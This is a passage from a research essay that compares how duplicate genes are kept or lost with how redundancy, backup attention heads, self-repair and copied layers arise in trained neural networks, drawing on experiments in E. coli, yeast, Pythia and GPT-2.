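3. Another mutation destroys one of the two limb switches. If it hits copy 1, that copy has no working switch left and is useless. If it hits copy 2, the organism needs copy 1 for the limbs and copy 2 for the brain.

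In the third step, the loss of copy 1 is more likely than a division of labour, because a mutation can ruin the protein itself as well as a switch. After the first step, selection would remove a mutation that ruins the protein from copy 2 but not from copy 1. The two outcomes would be equally likely if mutations destroyed only switches, and each switch equally often.

The model doesn't require any useful mutation. Selection only has to preserve what the original gene already did.

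*The limits of subfunctionalization* describes a likely example in mice. The genes *Hoxa1* and *Hoxb1* help determine the identity of segments of the developing hindbrain. *Hoxa1* is important for the fifth segment and *Hoxb1* for the fourth. *Hoxb1* also has a switch that keeps it active in response to the gene's own protein. Tvrdik and Capecchi added this switch to *Hoxa1* to reconstruct what a single ancestral gene might have looked like.

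Dividing the work preserves both genes but ends their redundancy, at least for the functions they have divided, so losing either copy now does harm. This may be one reason most human paralogs tested so far don't measurably buffer each other.

Other models avoid Ohno's dilemma by assuming that the new function came before the duplication. Many proteins have a weak side activity. If a change in the environment makes the side activity valuable, extra copies of the gene help immediately by producing more of the protein. Selection then preserves the copies while one of them improves.

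### A direct test of Ohno's argument

Mihajlovic and colleagues tested Ohno's argument in the bacterium *E. coli*, using a gene for a protein that glows about equally brightly in green and blue. Some bacteria had two working copies of the gene. The others had one working copy and one disabled copy, to keep the inserted DNA the same size in both groups. The researchers could turn on each copy separately.

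The researchers ran the experiment for five rounds, which they call generations. In each round, they introduced about two amino acid changes per gene copy, put the mutated genes into fresh bacteria and kept the cells that glowed best. They kept 60% of the cells in the first round, 1% in the second and 0.01% in each of the last three. They selected for several combinations of colours, but the results below are for green unless stated otherwise.

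The second copy did protect the bacteria at first. In the first round, mutations eliminated fluorescence in 73.7% of the single-copy variants but only 59% of the double-copy variants. If each copy failed independently with a probability of about 0.74, both would fail in about 55% of cases (0.74²). This is close to the measured 59%, so the protection was about what passive buffering would provide. In the second round, 36% of the double-copy variants still glowed after mutation, compared with 18.4% of the single-copy variants.

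This advantage disappeared from the third round, probably because so many cells had only one working copy left. One copy was inactive in 38% of cells after one generation and in 81% after four.

The short period of redundancy had some of the effects that Ohno predicted. After the first round, genes in the double-copy populations carried an average of 0.83 mutations that changed the protein, compared with 0.46 in the single-copy populations. One useful pair of mutations also passed a frequency of 1% in the third generation in the double-copy populations, instead of the fourth.

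But the protein's brightness did not evolve faster in the double-copy populations. They were brighter throughout, but they had started about 1.5 times as bright because they had two working genes. Relative to their starting brightness, the single-copy populations did at least as well in every round. When the researchers selected for both colours at once, they expected one copy to specialise in green and the other in blue, but found no such specialisation.

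The results support the objection about timing, at least for this gene. A spare copy might be more useful for a function that requires several mutations, since single mutations were enough to make this protein much greener. The mutation rate was also far higher than in nature.

One reviewer of *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* raised another limitation in the published reviews. New duplicates in nature usually lie next to each other and face the same way, which makes them unstable and often leads to further copies. Mihajlovic and colleagues deliberately prevented this by making the copies face opposite directions. This isolates the effect of redundancy but excludes the process by which additional copies could be useful from the start.

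### Eight heads where one is enough

Heads can become redundant without one being copied from another. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) showed this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. They trained it on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", in which the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the numbers are labels. The correct next label here is 0. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to find the earlier A and copy the label after it, which is what induction heads do.

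The model first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave an accuracy of about 50%. Its accuracy then rose sharply to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer. All eight heads in that layer acted as induction heads to some extent, head 3 most strongly.

Singh and colleagues then tested how many of the eight heads the model needed:

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
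| Switch off one second-layer head after training | Almost no loss of accuracy, except for one or two percentage points with head 3 |
| Switch off every second-layer head except head 3 | Accuracy of about 98% |
| Allow only one second-layer head throughout training | Nearly perfect accuracy whichever head they chose, but slower learning |

Several of the seven weaker heads could do much of the task alone, and the seven together did about as well as head 3, even though the first experiment alone would suggest that they do nothing useful.

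This redundancy differs from that of the backup heads in GPT-2 small, most of which contribute more after an ablation. The eight heads share a layer and can't respond when one of them is removed, so they resemble paralogs that together already make enough protein. Measuring accuracy also overstates the redundancy, because a model can become much less confident before it predicts the wrong label.

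The third experiment shows that the extra heads are useful during training even though the finished model hardly needs them. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network uses its extra capacity to learn faster. The heads also affect one another's development. Head 1 was the second to emerge when all eight trained together, but one of the slowest when it trained alone.

All of this happened without dropout. The heads started with different random weights, and the same training task pushed them towards the same solution. They are like unrelated genes that evolved similar functions.

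Singh and colleagues based the second experiment on earlier research on head pruning, the permanent deletion of heads from a trained model. By 2019, that research had found similar redundancy in larger language models. Such results show how many heads a trained model can lose, but not whether it needed them during training.

### A circuit that shrinks during training

Some circuits become more concentrated as training continues. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models learn to match a verb to its subject. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". They followed one training run of Pythia-1B and ten of Pythia-410M, each with a different random starting point.

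The models learned this early. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%, slightly higher than their final 91.7%, but the neurons responsible kept changing.

At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons active at the subject ("keys") by their estimated importance. They then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that passed two tests:

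- Replacing the group's outputs with averages removes at least half of the model's preference for the right verb.
- Replacing them with their values from the matching sentence about one key moves the preference at least halfway towards "is".

In Pythia-1B, this group shrank from about 42 neurons at step 8,000 to about 21 at step 18,000, and all 21 had been in the larger group. By step 50,000 it was back to about 41. Most of the smaller models also needed fewer neurons as training went on, with the number levelling off about halfway through. In two of the ten, it rose sharply after sudden increases in the training error. The attention heads that carried the information often changed as well.

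By the end of training, a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head could account for most of Pythia-1B's preference for the right verb. Yao and colleagues assembled the circuit by hand, and ablating it removed 78% of the preference. Ablating the same head and all the neurons in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, removed 83%.

The group of neurons may shrink because some stop contributing, which would resemble the loss of redundant copies, or because the strongest neurons contribute more while the rest stay the same. The measurements fit both explanations. The small circuit also isn't the whole mechanism, since a second head still carries some of the information. To find out whether redundancy declines, researchers would have to remove the strongest neurons at each checkpoint and measure how much the others compensate.

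Yao and colleagues don't know what causes the change. They suggest that the early, diffuse circuit may serve as scaffolding for a smaller, more specialised one.

### Why identical neurons stay identical

Ordinary training never copies one component's weights into another, but engineers sometimes do this to enlarge a trained model using little compute. They can widen a layer by copying neurons, deepen the network by copying layers, or copy one MLP layer several times so that different tokens can use different copies.

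*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) describes Net2Net, a common way to widen a layer. It splits a neuron into identical copies and scales down their outgoing weights so that together they contribute as much as the original did. The larger network computes exactly the same function as the smaller one.

Training can't separate the copies if they are exactly alike. To see why, take a neuron with one input *x*, an incoming weight *w* and an outgoing weight *a*. Its contribution to the next layer is *a*σ(*wx*), where σ is the neuron's activation function. With two copies, the contribution becomes:

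y = a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x)

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the error's sensitivity to that weight. For copy *i*, the chain rule gives:

gradient of aᵢ = g × σ(wᵢx)

gradient of wᵢ = g × aᵢ × σ′(wᵢx) × x

Here σ′ is the slope of the activation function, and *g* measures how the error responds to *y*. Both copies have the same *g* because they feed into the same sum. If w₁ = w₂ and a₁ = a₂, every term is the same for both copies, so their gradients are too. They therefore change by the same amount and stay identical after this step and every later one. More training data doesn't separate them, because both copies receive the same data.

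An uneven split breaks the tie. Suppose *w* is 2, *a* is 6, *x* and *g* are both 1, and the activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged. Training subtracts a tenth of the gradient from each weight:

| | Even split | Uneven split |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weights | 3 and 3 | 5.4 and 0.6 |
| Gradients of the incoming weights | 3 and 3 | 5.4 and 0.6 |
| Incoming weights after one step | 1.7 and 1.7 | 1.46 and 1.94 |

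Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, prove the general rule that the gradients of a copy's incoming weights are the original gradients multiplied by the copy's share of the original outgoing weights. *LEMON* (2023), a method for expanding models, uses unequal outgoing weights so that the copies receive different gradients. Engineers can also add a little random noise to the copies.

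Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, call the tie between identical copies a symmetry lock. They show that it also occurs with AdamW and Muon, two widely used training algorithms that keep a running record of past gradients. Copies that start with the same record keep receiving identical updates. They broke the lock by erasing only the new copy's record and temporarily giving it a higher learning rate.

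They tested this by doubling the width of parts of a language model halfway through training. In one experiment, the final errors were as follows:

| Model | Final error |
|---|---|
| Narrow throughout | 2.367 |
| Widened by copying, with no steps to break the lock | 2.328 |
| Widened by copying, with steps to break the lock | 2.315 |
| Wide from the start | 2.310 |

Letting the copies diverge clearly helped. But the second model already closed about two thirds of the gap between the narrow and the wide model, which is surprising if its copies stayed identical, because a network with identical pairs can't compute anything that the narrow network couldn't. Small asymmetries may have separated the copies anyway, or the copying may have changed training in some other way.

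Duplicate genes, by contrast, diverge by default, because the first chance mutation changes one copy and leaves the other alone. *Evolution of a New Function by Degenerative Mutation in Cephalochordate Steroid Receptors* points out that the major models of duplicate genes also assume that a mutation in one copy has no effect on the other's functions. Copied neurons are less independent even after they have diverged, because a change in one affects the error of the whole network and therefore the next update to the other.

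### Copied layers that stay similar

Copied layers don't have this problem, because they sit at different depths and so receive different inputs and different gradients.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters by starting with four layers and repeatedly inserting copies of four layers in the middle. The copies could diverge during training, but at the end the weights of their MLP layers were still similar from one block of four to another. In a model trained at full depth from the start, these similarities were close to zero.

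The layers' roles also repeated from block to block. Skipping the second layer of a middle block especially disrupted later computation, and the third layer of each block used the output of almost all the layers before it. *Fast Speech Foundation Model Distillation Using Interleaved Stacking* (2026) also found that most copied layers in a speech model stayed very similar to their originals after training.

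Although the models with copied layers had many similar layers, skipping late layers damaged them more than it damaged the ordinary model. The ordinary model had nearly reached its final performance on one reasoning task by layer 18 of 24, whereas the others kept improving until the last layer. Swapping two copied blocks, however, did less damage than swapping groups of layers in the ordinary model, and the copied blocks could be reordered with much less harm than being skipped.

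*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) traced individual heads through the copying in a model with 3 billion parameters that had grown from 4 to 36 layers. Its twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four layers. Ten came from two heads that were strong induction heads before the first copying step. The other two came from heads that were weak at first and developed the behaviour later. One of the two strong original heads was no longer among the top twelve, although three of its copies were.

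Unlike the backup heads in ordinary models, these heads are related by copying. It is less clear whether they can mask each other's loss. When the researchers ablated larger groups of induction heads, the model lost more of its ability to use earlier text than an ordinary model did. They ranked heads by strength and removed them in groups, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only one member of a family is missing.

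### Copying one layer into several experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, several MLP layers, called experts, replace a single MLP layer, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Engineers can convert an ordinary model by copying its existing MLP layer into every expert and then continuing training.

*SpikingBrain* (2025) reports that random routing and variation in the data gradually break the symmetry between the copies, because different experts process different tokens. *Marco-MoE* (2026), however, describes identical experts as slow to specialise. Both may be right, because if the router initially assigns tokens almost at random, each expert receives a similar mix of text and their gradients differ only a little.

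*Marco-MoE* therefore resets part of each copy to random values, which also destroys some of what the original layer had learned. *SPRI* (2026) found that when training data was scarce, similar earlier methods did worse than training the original model further, even when they made the experts more diverse. Ohno's dilemma involves a similar conflict between preserving an old function and leaving a copy free to change.

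### Which fates have a counterpart in networks

Of the reasons duplicate genes are kept, dosage has the closest counterpart among attention heads. The eight heads that Singh and colleagues studied add to one another's effect, and having all of them helps the model learn sooner. But unlike the benefit of a duplicate gene, this benefit comes mostly during training, and the extra heads have little effect on the finished model's accuracy.

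Experts that start as copies and come to handle different tokens partly resemble duplicate genes that divide an old function between them. But the experts specialise because they receive different training, whereas in the model that Force and colleagues proposed, the gene copies divide the function because each has lost a different part of it.

The evidence for new functions is weaker. Copied layers do become indispensable, but their roles follow such a regular repeating pattern that they seem to apply an old function again at a later stage. Two of the twelve strongest induction heads came from heads that were initially weak at induction, but other heads in the model already performed it.

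Loss of function is harder to compare between genes and heads. The agreement circuit shrank, but training changes each weight in the direction that should reduce the error, so a useful backup head doesn't face the constant risk of random damage that mutation poses to a gene.

Even weight decay, a common training method that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, doesn't favour the loss of one of two similar neurons. If decay reduces the outgoing weights of 5.4 and 0.6 from the earlier example by a tenth, they become 4.86 and 0.54. As long as the neurons still respond alike, their outgoing weights have equal gradients, so training restores the missing 0.6 in equal parts. The weights become 5.16 and 0.84, which are closer together than before. Two similar neurons can therefore both survive, while mutations tend to eliminate one of two identical genes.

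Two copies of a neuron can also remain exactly identical throughout training, which is very unlikely for genes that mutate independently. Such a pair would make a poor backup, because removing either neuron removes half of the original contribution unless components in later layers compensate.

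## Whether tolerance to losing a part is selected for or a by-product

A network or an organism can contain spare parts even if nothing selected for tolerance to damage. The small transformer in the previous section formed eight induction heads though one would have been enough, apparently because having many sped up learning. If so, its tolerance to losing a head was a side effect. Biologists have long argued over whether the same is true of genes, and their main explanations apply quite well to networks.

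### Three explanations from biology

Libiseller-Egger, Coltman and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness*, sort the explanations into three groups:

- *Adaptive*: natural selection favours tolerance to mutations directly.
- *Congruent*: selection favours tolerance to changes in the environment, such as heat or a missing nutrient, and tolerance to mutations comes with it.
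- *Intrinsic*: tolerance follows from how complex networks are built, whatever selection favours.

They think a combination is more likely than any one of these alone.

Proulx, Nuzhdin and Promislow (2007), in *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome*, give an example of the congruent explanation. Selection may favour an enzyme with excess capacity because it keeps working when conditions vary. That capacity also helps when a mutation makes the enzyme less efficient.

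### Why selection for a spare copy is weak

A spare gene helps only the individuals whose main copy has broken, whereas a heatwave or a famine can affect a whole population at once. If mutations disable a certain gene in one of every million offspring, and its loss is fatal, a perfect spare would save that one offspring, an advantage of roughly 0.000001 per generation.

Chance also changes how common a gene is, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. Selection outweighs chance only if a gene's advantage is larger than roughly one divided by the population size. In a population of 10,000, this threshold is 0.0001, a hundred times the spare's advantage. In a population of 100 million, it falls to 0.00000001, and selection can favour the spare. A higher mutation rate also increases the spare's advantage, because the spare is needed more often.

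One might expect selection to favour spares for the most important genes. But Proulx and colleagues point out that the benefit of buffering mutations hardly depends on how much harm each mutation does. In a simple model, a mutation arises at rate *u* and lowers fitness by *s*. Selection removes its carriers at rate *s*, so their share of the population settles near *u*/*s*. The average loss of fitness is then:

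(u/s) × s = u

A mutation that reduces fitness by 1% stays in the population about a hundred times as long as a fatal one, so about a hundred times as many individuals carry it. The population's total loss of fitness is therefore the same in both cases and depends on how often mutations break the gene.

Mutations destroy spare gene copies at about the same rate as the originals, so even in a huge population, the advantage of having a spare is no larger than the rate at which spares are lost. This is probably why the second gene copy protected the bacteria only briefly in the *E. coli* experiment on Ohno's hypothesis.

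### Tests in yeast and in models of metabolism

Although direct selection should be weak, Proulx and colleagues looked for signs of it in yeast. For more than 5,000 genes, they measured how steady expression stayed across 35 environments and across 167 strains that each lacked a gene. Genes with steadier expression across environments also tended to have steadier expression across the strains, with a rank correlation of 0.26, as the congruent explanation predicts.

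If selection acted directly, it should also have made some genes' expression especially steady when other genes are missing, namely those whose proteins interact with many others, because they could dampen the effects of many mutations. The number of interaction partners did correlate with this steadiness, at 0.097. The correlation with steadiness across environments was only 0.037, which was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. The researchers conclude that direct selection played a part. But a correlation of 0.1 explains only about 1% of the variation, and well-connected genes may differ from others in many ways. Steady expression is also not the same as surviving the loss of a gene.

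*Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* (Lehner, 2010) provides stronger support for the congruent explanation. Lehner compared 4,656 yeast strains that each lacked one gene. Strains that grew poorly in many environments also tended to be vulnerable to many second mutations (rank correlation 0.39). Two separate surveys of environmental sensitivity agreed with each other no better than this, so measurement noise probably hides part of the link.

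Lehner infers that selection for coping with the environment often increases tolerance to mutations as a side effect. The correlation fits this inference, but it can't show which kind of tolerance selection acted on. It could also arise because a strain that is already weak does badly under any additional burden.

Libiseller-Egger and colleagues found evidence against the congruent explanation in computer models of metabolism for 489 strains of bacteria and fungi. They calculated the probability that random mutations, each disabling one chemical reaction, would stop a strain from growing. If versatility in different environments brought tolerance to mutations, this probability should have been lower for strains that can live on many carbon sources, but they found no correlation.

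This conflicts with the yeast results less than it seems to. The models lose reactions rather than genes, so two paralogs that carry out the same reaction count as one part. The result therefore concerns alternative pathways and provides little evidence about duplicate genes. The range of usable carbon sources is also only one kind of environmental tolerance.

The same study illustrates how tolerance could be intrinsic. In the *E. coli* model, 285 reactions are essential whether the cell feeds on glucose or glutamate. Eight more are essential only on glucose, and three of these help to transport ammonium, a source of nitrogen. Glutamate already contains nitrogen, so switching from glucose to glutamate lets the cell tolerate mutations that remove those three reactions, without any evolution.

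*Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues, 2024) reviews a related dispute about Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold. When researchers impair Hsp90 in fruit flies, previously hidden genetic differences cause eye defects in one strain and wing defects in another. Hsp90 therefore looks like a system for masking mutations. Critics reply that impairing almost any gene might expose hidden differences, in which case the masking needs no special explanation. The dispute is hard to settle by studying organisms, because they all have a history of selection.

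### What ordinary training can favour

We know the exact selection criterion for a neural network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the intact network predicts its training text. This training doesn't remove heads, so the loss doesn't measure how the network responds to ablation.

Suppose the right word needs a score of 2, and head 1 always supplies it. In one network, a later head adds nothing. In another, the later head reads what head 1 wrote and adds whatever is missing:

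| | Without a spare | With a spare |
|---|---|---|
| Score, intact network | 2 | 2 |
| Score after removing head 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Failures in ordinary training | 0% | 0% |
| Failures if training drops each head 10% of the time | 10% | 1% |

If the two networks give the same outputs on every training text, they have the same loss, so the loss does not favor the network with the spare, even if they respond very differently to ablation.

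The argument has two gaps. First, the loss isn't the only influence on the weights. Redundant heads can speed up learning, while weight decay would slowly shrink the weights of a head that never did anything. Second, two networks that behave alike on one kind of sentence may differ on others. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues say they think training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant parts, but that redundancy is more likely when researchers look at only a small part of what the model learned to do. A head that is idle in the Mary-and-John sentences may be useful elsewhere, as some of the backup name movers are.

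Training can favour the parts that perform self-repair for reasons unrelated to damage. Copy suppression, for example, seems to respond to overshoot in the intact model's predictions. Compensation also declines in larger models, which one would not expect if training had favoured it for its own sake.

### What dropout adds

With dropout, the network has to predict the training text with a random selection of its activations set to zero. Training lowers the average loss over many damaged versions of the network, so two networks that give the same outputs when intact can have different training losses.

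The last row of the table shows the effect in an idealised case where training drops whole heads. Without a spare, the network fails whenever head 1 is missing, 10% of the time. With a spare, it fails only when both heads are missing, 1% of the time. The spare head therefore prevents about 90,000 times as many failures as the spare gene in the earlier example. A spare that natural selection would hardly favour could matter a great deal in training with dropout.

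Wang and colleagues proposed that dropout caused the backup heads they had found in GPT-2 small. They suggested that training had optimised the model to cope with faulty parts, and said that the origin of the effect needed more study.

GPT-2's dropout removes single activations, not whole heads. Each attention layer of GPT-2 small adds 768 numbers to the residual stream at each position. A dropout rate of 0.1 would remove about 77 of them at random. Each number is a sum over all twelve heads, so every head would lose a little of its output. A network could cope with this by spreading each signal over many of the 768 numbers, without a second head that can do the same job.

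Dropout on attention weights, which many transformers also use, comes closer to removing a head. It would sometimes cut a name mover's attention to "Mary" while other heads kept theirs. So the mismatch weakens the hypothesis but doesn't rule it out.

### Evidence for and against dropout

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which is the clearest evidence that dropout is not a necessary cause. Llama-7B also shows self-repair, and *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that LLaMA's developers did not report using dropout. Dropout could still make self-repair stronger, or favour one form of it over another.

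Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured redundancy, meaning information that each of two neurons carries by itself, in tiny networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons. They found that dropout increased redundancy both when the task was to repeat the first of two inputs and when it was to report whether the two inputs differed.

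The researchers then removed neurons permanently, without further training. Networks trained with dropout to copy an input kept working until more than half of their neurons were gone. Dropout gave much less protection to networks that had to compare two inputs, which remained fragile when they lost the neurons that combined the information. Name moving is also a copying task, but these networks had only ten neurons and were far simpler than a language model.

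In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) got a different result with ResNet50, a much larger network that recognises images. (This is Vedant Nanda, not the Neel Nanda who studied self-repair with Rushing.) They took random subsets of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer before the output and trained a new classifier on each subset. On one task with ten kinds of images, classifiers using 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy.

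Nanda and colleagues trained further versions of the classifier with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 in one layer. They expected dropout to increase redundancy, but it made almost no difference. The width of the layer mattered much more. When the layer had only eight neurons, the classifier needed nearly all of them. They suggest that redundancy may be inevitable once a layer is wide enough, which is close to the intrinsic explanation in biology.

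The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Proca and colleagues tested whether the damaged network still worked. Nanda and colleagues tested whether a newly trained classifier could still extract the information, which could be present in neurons that the original network hardly used. Neither study measured self-repair, so both are better evidence about passive buffering.

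One indirect hint comes from *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, which reports that it was easier to edit specific things a language model had learned when the model was trained without dropout. Dropout may cause a model to store the same information in several places, so that an edit to one leaves the others intact, although edits can also fail for other reasons.

### Corrupted inputs as a changed environment

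The congruent explanation also has a counterpart in neural networks. A language model's environment is its input, and real text contains typing errors, missing words and irrelevant passages. A model that learns to cope with these might also cope better with the loss of a head, since both alter the residual stream that later layers receive.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models recover from damaged inputs. They trained small transformers without MLP layers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only correct sequences. In the tests, they replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers, always leaving the last one intact. The larger, ten-layer model still got half the answers right when about 40% of the numbers were wrong.

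The model also tolerated some internal damage. The researchers disabled four, six or all eight of the heads in one layer by making them attend equally to all earlier positions. Averaged over layers, accuracy on the corrupted sequences stayed close to its level with the heads intact.

This looks like congruence, but training did not explicitly favour either kind of tolerance to inputs, since the model saw no corrupted sequences. The task may partly explain the tolerance. A sequence of 40 or more numbers with a constant step repeats the same information many times, so a model can lose many of the numbers and still infer the rule. Garg and Beck also used a dropout rate of 0.1, which exposed the model to internal damage during training. Their results therefore can't separate the congruent explanation from the effects of dropout.

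After further training on sequences with half of the numbers corrupted, the level of corruption at which the model got half of the answers right rose from 40% to 90%. Its accuracy on correct sequences hardly changed. Removing heads before and after this extra training would be a good test of congruence. If training on corrupted sequences also made the model more tolerant of missing heads on correct sequences, the two kinds of tolerance would be causally linked, not just correlated.

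Nanda and colleagues ran something close to this test on image networks, comparing an ordinary ResNet50 with one trained on images subtly altered to mislead it. The network trained on altered images had more internal redundancy on all four image datasets. Training with dropout, which damages the inside of the network rather than its inputs, barely changed redundancy. This is probably the best evidence so far for a congruent effect in networks, though it again concerns what information the neurons hold, not how later layers respond to a loss.

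### Layers that partly cancel each other

The most informative case for the intrinsic explanation is a form of opposition that occurs in models without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. They measured the cosine between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In five of seven model families, the cosine averaged about −0.2 for neighbouring layers, so on average each layer cancelled part of what the previous one had added.

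When the researchers doubled the earlier layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. Removing the output sometimes made the next layer write in the same direction as the missing output. This effect, strongest early in the network, resembles self-repair, although the researchers caution that it may have a separate cause.

They interpret the cancellation as proposal and rejection, where one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. They did not test this. If it were right, the cancellation would be a specialised function that training had favoured for its own sake.

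Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested it by replacing a layer's output with other vectors of the same length and running the next layer again. Even a random vector met opposition, which they call damping. In the six models with the clearest cancellation, they divided it as follows:

| Source of the cancellation | Share |
|---|---|
| Damping that any random direction receives | 55–70% |
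| Extra damping of the kinds of vectors the previous layer writes | 26–41% |
| Damping specific to what the layer wrote for this token | −2% to 12% |

(In models that cancel only weakly, the first share was 40–50%.) The next layer also damped the helpful and harmful parts of the output at almost the same rate, whereas a mechanism for rejecting mistakes should have damped the harmful parts more.

In most recent models, the damping comes from the MLP layers, where many neurons have a gate that controls how much of a signal passes through. The usual gate functions are slightly negative when the gate is closed, so the neuron still passes on a small, reversed version of its input. If the neuron's output direction resembles its input direction, this output partly cancels the input.

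Damping of this kind would produce some self-repair automatically. In Llama-3.2-1B, for every unit the previous layer wrote, the next MLP wrote about 0.5 units less in the same direction. Ablating the previous layer's output also removes this damping, which immediately offsets about half of the loss in that direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it offsets about a third. These are amounts in the residual stream, and neither study converts them into a share of a lost logit, which would also depend on the later layers.

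Dam and Gopalakrishnan also removed the negative part of the gate function. In a single MLP of Qwen2.5-0.5B, this reduced the damping from 0.34 to about zero and almost eliminated the cancellation. When they phased out the negative part during further training, the rest of the network did not rebuild the damping, although the model's predictions became somewhat worse.

Damping is much the same for random vectors as for real ones, so it can't have developed to protect a particular function. This fits the intrinsic explanation well. But the network's design alone doesn't produce damping. Over the training of OLMo-1B, it grew from almost zero to 0.30, so the weights have to develop in a way that allows it, and it is unclear why they do.

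Damping also accounts for only part of self-repair. It can't explain why a backup head copies "Mary" in particular, because that requires a head that finds the right name.

Patrawala and colleagues found no cancellation in the GPT-2 or Phi families and tentatively attributed this to the models' use of dropout after the attention and MLP layers. Dam and Gopalakrishnan did find damping in GPT-2, from a different group of neurons. These findings are compatible because neighbouring layers cancel only if the damping is greater than what the next layer would write in the same direction anyway. If dropout does reduce cancellation, it could favour backup heads while weakening another source of repair, and a measurement of total self-repair might then show no change.

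### An experiment that would decide

GPT-2 small and the Chinchilla model differ in size, data and design as well as in dropout, so comparing them can't isolate dropout's effect. The direct test would compare self-repair in models that differ only in dropout rate. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* describes suitable versions of Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained with dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The trained models are public, but there seems to be no published comparison of self-repair in them.

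The comparison could work like this:

1. Switch dropout off and find the main name-moving heads in each model separately, because different training runs may give the job to different heads.
2. Remove heads until every model has lost the same direct contribution to the logit difference.
3. Measure how much of the loss each model restores, and how much of that comes from backup heads, copy suppression, MLP layers and the final normalisation.
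4. Remove the main heads and the suspected backups together, with random heads as a control.

If dropout creates backups, backup heads should restore a larger share of a removed head's effect in models trained with higher dropout rates. If that share stays about the same, the backups are probably a by-product of ordinary training.

The models without dropout were also the most capable, so a difference in repair might reflect how well each model had learned the task rather than dropout itself. Comparing each dropout model with an earlier, equally accurate checkpoint of the dropout-free model would help control for this. Training several models at each dropout rate would also help, because chance differences between runs may affect repair too.

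The same study trained models with dropout during only the first 35% of training. If these models had extra backups early on and then lost them, the backups would resemble duplicate genes that decay once selection no longer preserves them. If the backups remained, a short period of damage would have had a lasting effect.

Researchers could also train a set of models with whole heads dropped at random, which would match the damage done in an ablation. Suppose these models repaired themselves better than models trained without dropout, while ordinary dropout made no difference. Then Wang and colleagues would be right that training on damaged networks can produce backup heads, but probably wrong about where GPT-2's backup heads came from.

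## Whether a function that persists in different heads has been inherited

Attention heads can lose their roles during training as well as through ablation. The model often keeps performing the task because other heads now fill those roles. Whether these heads have inherited the function depends on what inheriting a function requires. Philosophers of biology have long argued about this, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about attention heads.

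### Roles that move between heads

The best evidence that functions outlast particular heads comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training, using 154 saved versions of each model, and searched for the circuits behind four simple tasks. One was the Mary-and-John task, and another was completing the end date of a war so that it falls after the start date. The date task depends partly on successor heads, which find an item in a sequence, such as a number or a weekday, and promote the next one.

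In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, its main successor, lost the role towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 began to show more of the same behaviour. The model's performance stayed roughly stable throughout.

Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the method had changed along with the heads. The finished circuit has the same three broad steps as the one in GPT-2 small. For each step, they ablated the heads that should matter and measured the damage as a share of the damage from ablating every head that could affect that step. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. It did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles, in any of the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

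This is good evidence that the broad method persists, but weaker evidence about the details, because at a score of 50%, heads outside the description account for half of the effect.

Other studies find a similar turnover. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared the first induction heads to appear in three models with those present at the end of training. It measured overlap as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.33 in both Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

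The same overlap can result from different histories. In OLMo 1B, new heads joined the circuit and none dropped out, whereas in Pythia 1B and OLMoE, some heads replaced others. A circuit that started with four heads and gained eight would have an overlap of 4/12, or 0.33, without losing any.

Yao and colleagues found that heads in the circuit that matches verbs to subjects were replaced during training. In Pythia-1B, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried almost all of the information early on. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important and 15.2 was a weaker second channel. None of the models they examined had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training.

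A head that loses its role can become harmful. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) traced one task through three heads in layer 7. Head 7.4 contributed early, 7.5 was prominent at step 3,000, and 7.2 still contributed at the end. By step 32,000, removing 7.4 or 7.5 improved the result.

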